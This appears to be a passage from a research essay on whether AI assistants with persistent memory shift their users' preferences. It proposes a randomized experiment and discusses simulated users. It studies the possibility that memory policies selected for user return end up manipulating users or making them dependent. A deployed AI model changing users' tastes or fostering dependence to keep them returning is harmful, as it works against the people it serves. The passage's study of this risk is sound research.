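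Most other long-term studies can't separate the effects of memory from those of the rest of the product. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compares people who used AI actively with a baseline group, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compares a companion chatbot with word games. After the second study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group kept using the chatbot, while 40 of 65 in the word-game group kept playing. This is some evidence that companion chatbots are not unusually habit-forming, at least for people who were asked to try one.

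### Whether the store only tracked a change

A good memory system should update its notes when a user changes for any reason. If a user has a baby, her questions will shift towards sleep and feeding, and the system will add notes about both. Accurate notes would show the same pattern whether they caused the change or only recorded it, so the fact that a user and her notes changed together doesn't show that the notes changed her.

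Checking whether the record or the change in the user came first may not show whether the assistant influenced her. An assistant could note that a user is "thinking about a career change" months before she resigns. The note comes first because she had already mentioned her plans, and she might have resigned without ever using an assistant.

The memory trials show why a comparison group matters. In the five-day trial, closeness rose in the other groups as well as the memory group, so the rise wasn't an effect of being remembered. Without the other groups, it would have looked like one. The rise might not be entirely due to the AI either, because no group spent the week without it.

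Users' experience with other chatbots can also affect what a system records about them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) gave people who already had AI companions a generic study chatbot for a month. Their perceptions of their own companions predicted how they saw the new one, and from the third week their responses to the two grew more alike. If the study chatbot had kept notes, they might have recorded a growing attachment that another product had done much to cause.

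Longer studies have more time to detect change but often less control over its causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less human interaction and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for dropout, but users chose for themselves whether to seek companionship, so those who were already withdrawing from friends may have turned to chatbots more. Of the 439, 108 no longer used chatbots at all, which counts as auto-induced shift only if the system caused them to stop.

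In an invented example, the average score for how much people like warm replies rises over six months from 50 to 62 among users with memory, from 50 to 60 among similar users whose memory store is always empty, and from 50 to 57 among people with no assistant. Of the 12-point rise among users with memory, 7 points would have happened anyway, 3 came from using the assistant and 2 came from memory. The note "prefers warm replies" would be equally true whichever of these causes had changed a user's tastes.

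### An experiment that would separate the views

No published study combines the comparisons needed to distinguish the three views, but a company could run one in two stages. In the first stage, it would assign each user in one group to one of perhaps 20 write policies for at least a month, then pick the policy with the highest same-session ratings and the policy with the highest 30-day return rate. If the same policy ranked highest on both measures, the company would need to test a wider range of policies.

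In the second stage, it would randomly divide new users into four groups for six months.

| | Policy chosen by same-session rating | Policy chosen by later return |
|---|---|---|
| **Store persists** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Store resets before each conversation** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Everyone would stay in one group throughout, with no context swapping. A fifth group would have no assistant. A background job would write notes for all four assistant groups, but it would keep the notes for groups 3 and 4 in an archive that the assistant never reads. If the archived notes showed the same changes in users as the live notes, that would be good evidence that the store was tracking changes it hadn't caused.

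Researchers would measure people's preferences away from the assistant, before the study and at the end of the six months. On a separate website, people could rate a fixed set of blunt and warm answers without knowing where they came from, say who they would ask for help with a problem, and write a short letter unaided. Using the same answers both times would let researchers see changes in people that the assistant's own answers could otherwise hide. The company would also record what people asked the assistant about and how often they returned.

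After the six months, everyone in the four assistant groups would get the same assistant with an empty store for one more month. If group 2 had been returning more often only because its notes were useful, its advantage should fade, but some of it should remain if the notes had changed people's habits.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The notes change the answers, but people's preferences, messages and return rates are the same in all four assistant groups and the group with no assistant shows the same preferences | Feedback runs only through the store, so memory is auto-induced shift only if notes count as input |
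| Preferences change by the same amount in all five groups | People were changing anyway, and the store tracked it |
| The four assistant groups change equally, and more than the group with no assistant | The assistant changes its users, but memory adds nothing |
| Groups 1 and 2 change equally, and more than groups 3 and 4 | Memory changes users as a side effect, with no sign that selecting on return favours this |
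| Group 2 changes most and still returns more often in the final month | Selecting on return has favoured a policy that changes users |

The last result would be the strongest evidence for the outer-loop view, but a single winning policy might change people by coincidence. To check, a company could test several of the best policies on each measure in the second stage. If the policies that brought more people back also tended to change them more, coincidence would be a less likely explanation.

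The design would not show whether a frozen assistant can optimize by itself. To test that, the company could remove all records of users' reactions from half of the persistent stores and leave the plain facts. If the assistant shifted towards what users had rewarded, but only in the half that kept the records, it would be learning from approval. If users' own tastes also shifted further in the half that kept them, the learning would be changing users too.

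A study of this kind would need to be large. The four-week trial had about 1,000 people on each side of its memory comparison, which gave a margin of about 2.5 points. If people varied by a similar amount in the new study, comparing groups 1 and 2 with the same precision would take about 1,000 people in each, or 4,000 across the four assistant groups. Detecting a 1-point effect would take many more. The researchers would also need a rule for stopping early, because group 2 might receive a policy that keeps people coming back by making them dependent.

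### What simulated users could test

A company could run the first stage on simulated users before involving real ones. It could try thousands of write policies and see whether selecting on return tends to find ones that change the simulated users. It could also run the same simulated user twice from the same starting point, once with memory and once without, which is impossible with a person. These simulations would be a good test of whether the selection process can find such a policy.

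A simulation would be much weaker evidence about whether memory changes people, because its designers have to decide how a simulated user's tastes respond to the answers she gets, as Krueger and colleagues did for the readers of their news recommender. If the designers assume that every warm reply makes a user lonelier, a policy that produces warm replies will make her lonelier because of that assumption.

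Having a language model play the user avoids writing that rule by hand, but models' stated beliefs can shift as text builds up in their context, so a simulated user may change for reasons that don't apply to people. Simulated conversations can also seem artificial. When Bensal and colleagues asked people to judge real and simulated conversations, 96% of the real ones were rated "very realistic" by at least one of four judges, compared with 82% of the simulated ones about morality and only 38% of those about science. Even a simulated user who sounds convincing for a few turns may be a poor guide to how someone's habits change over six months.
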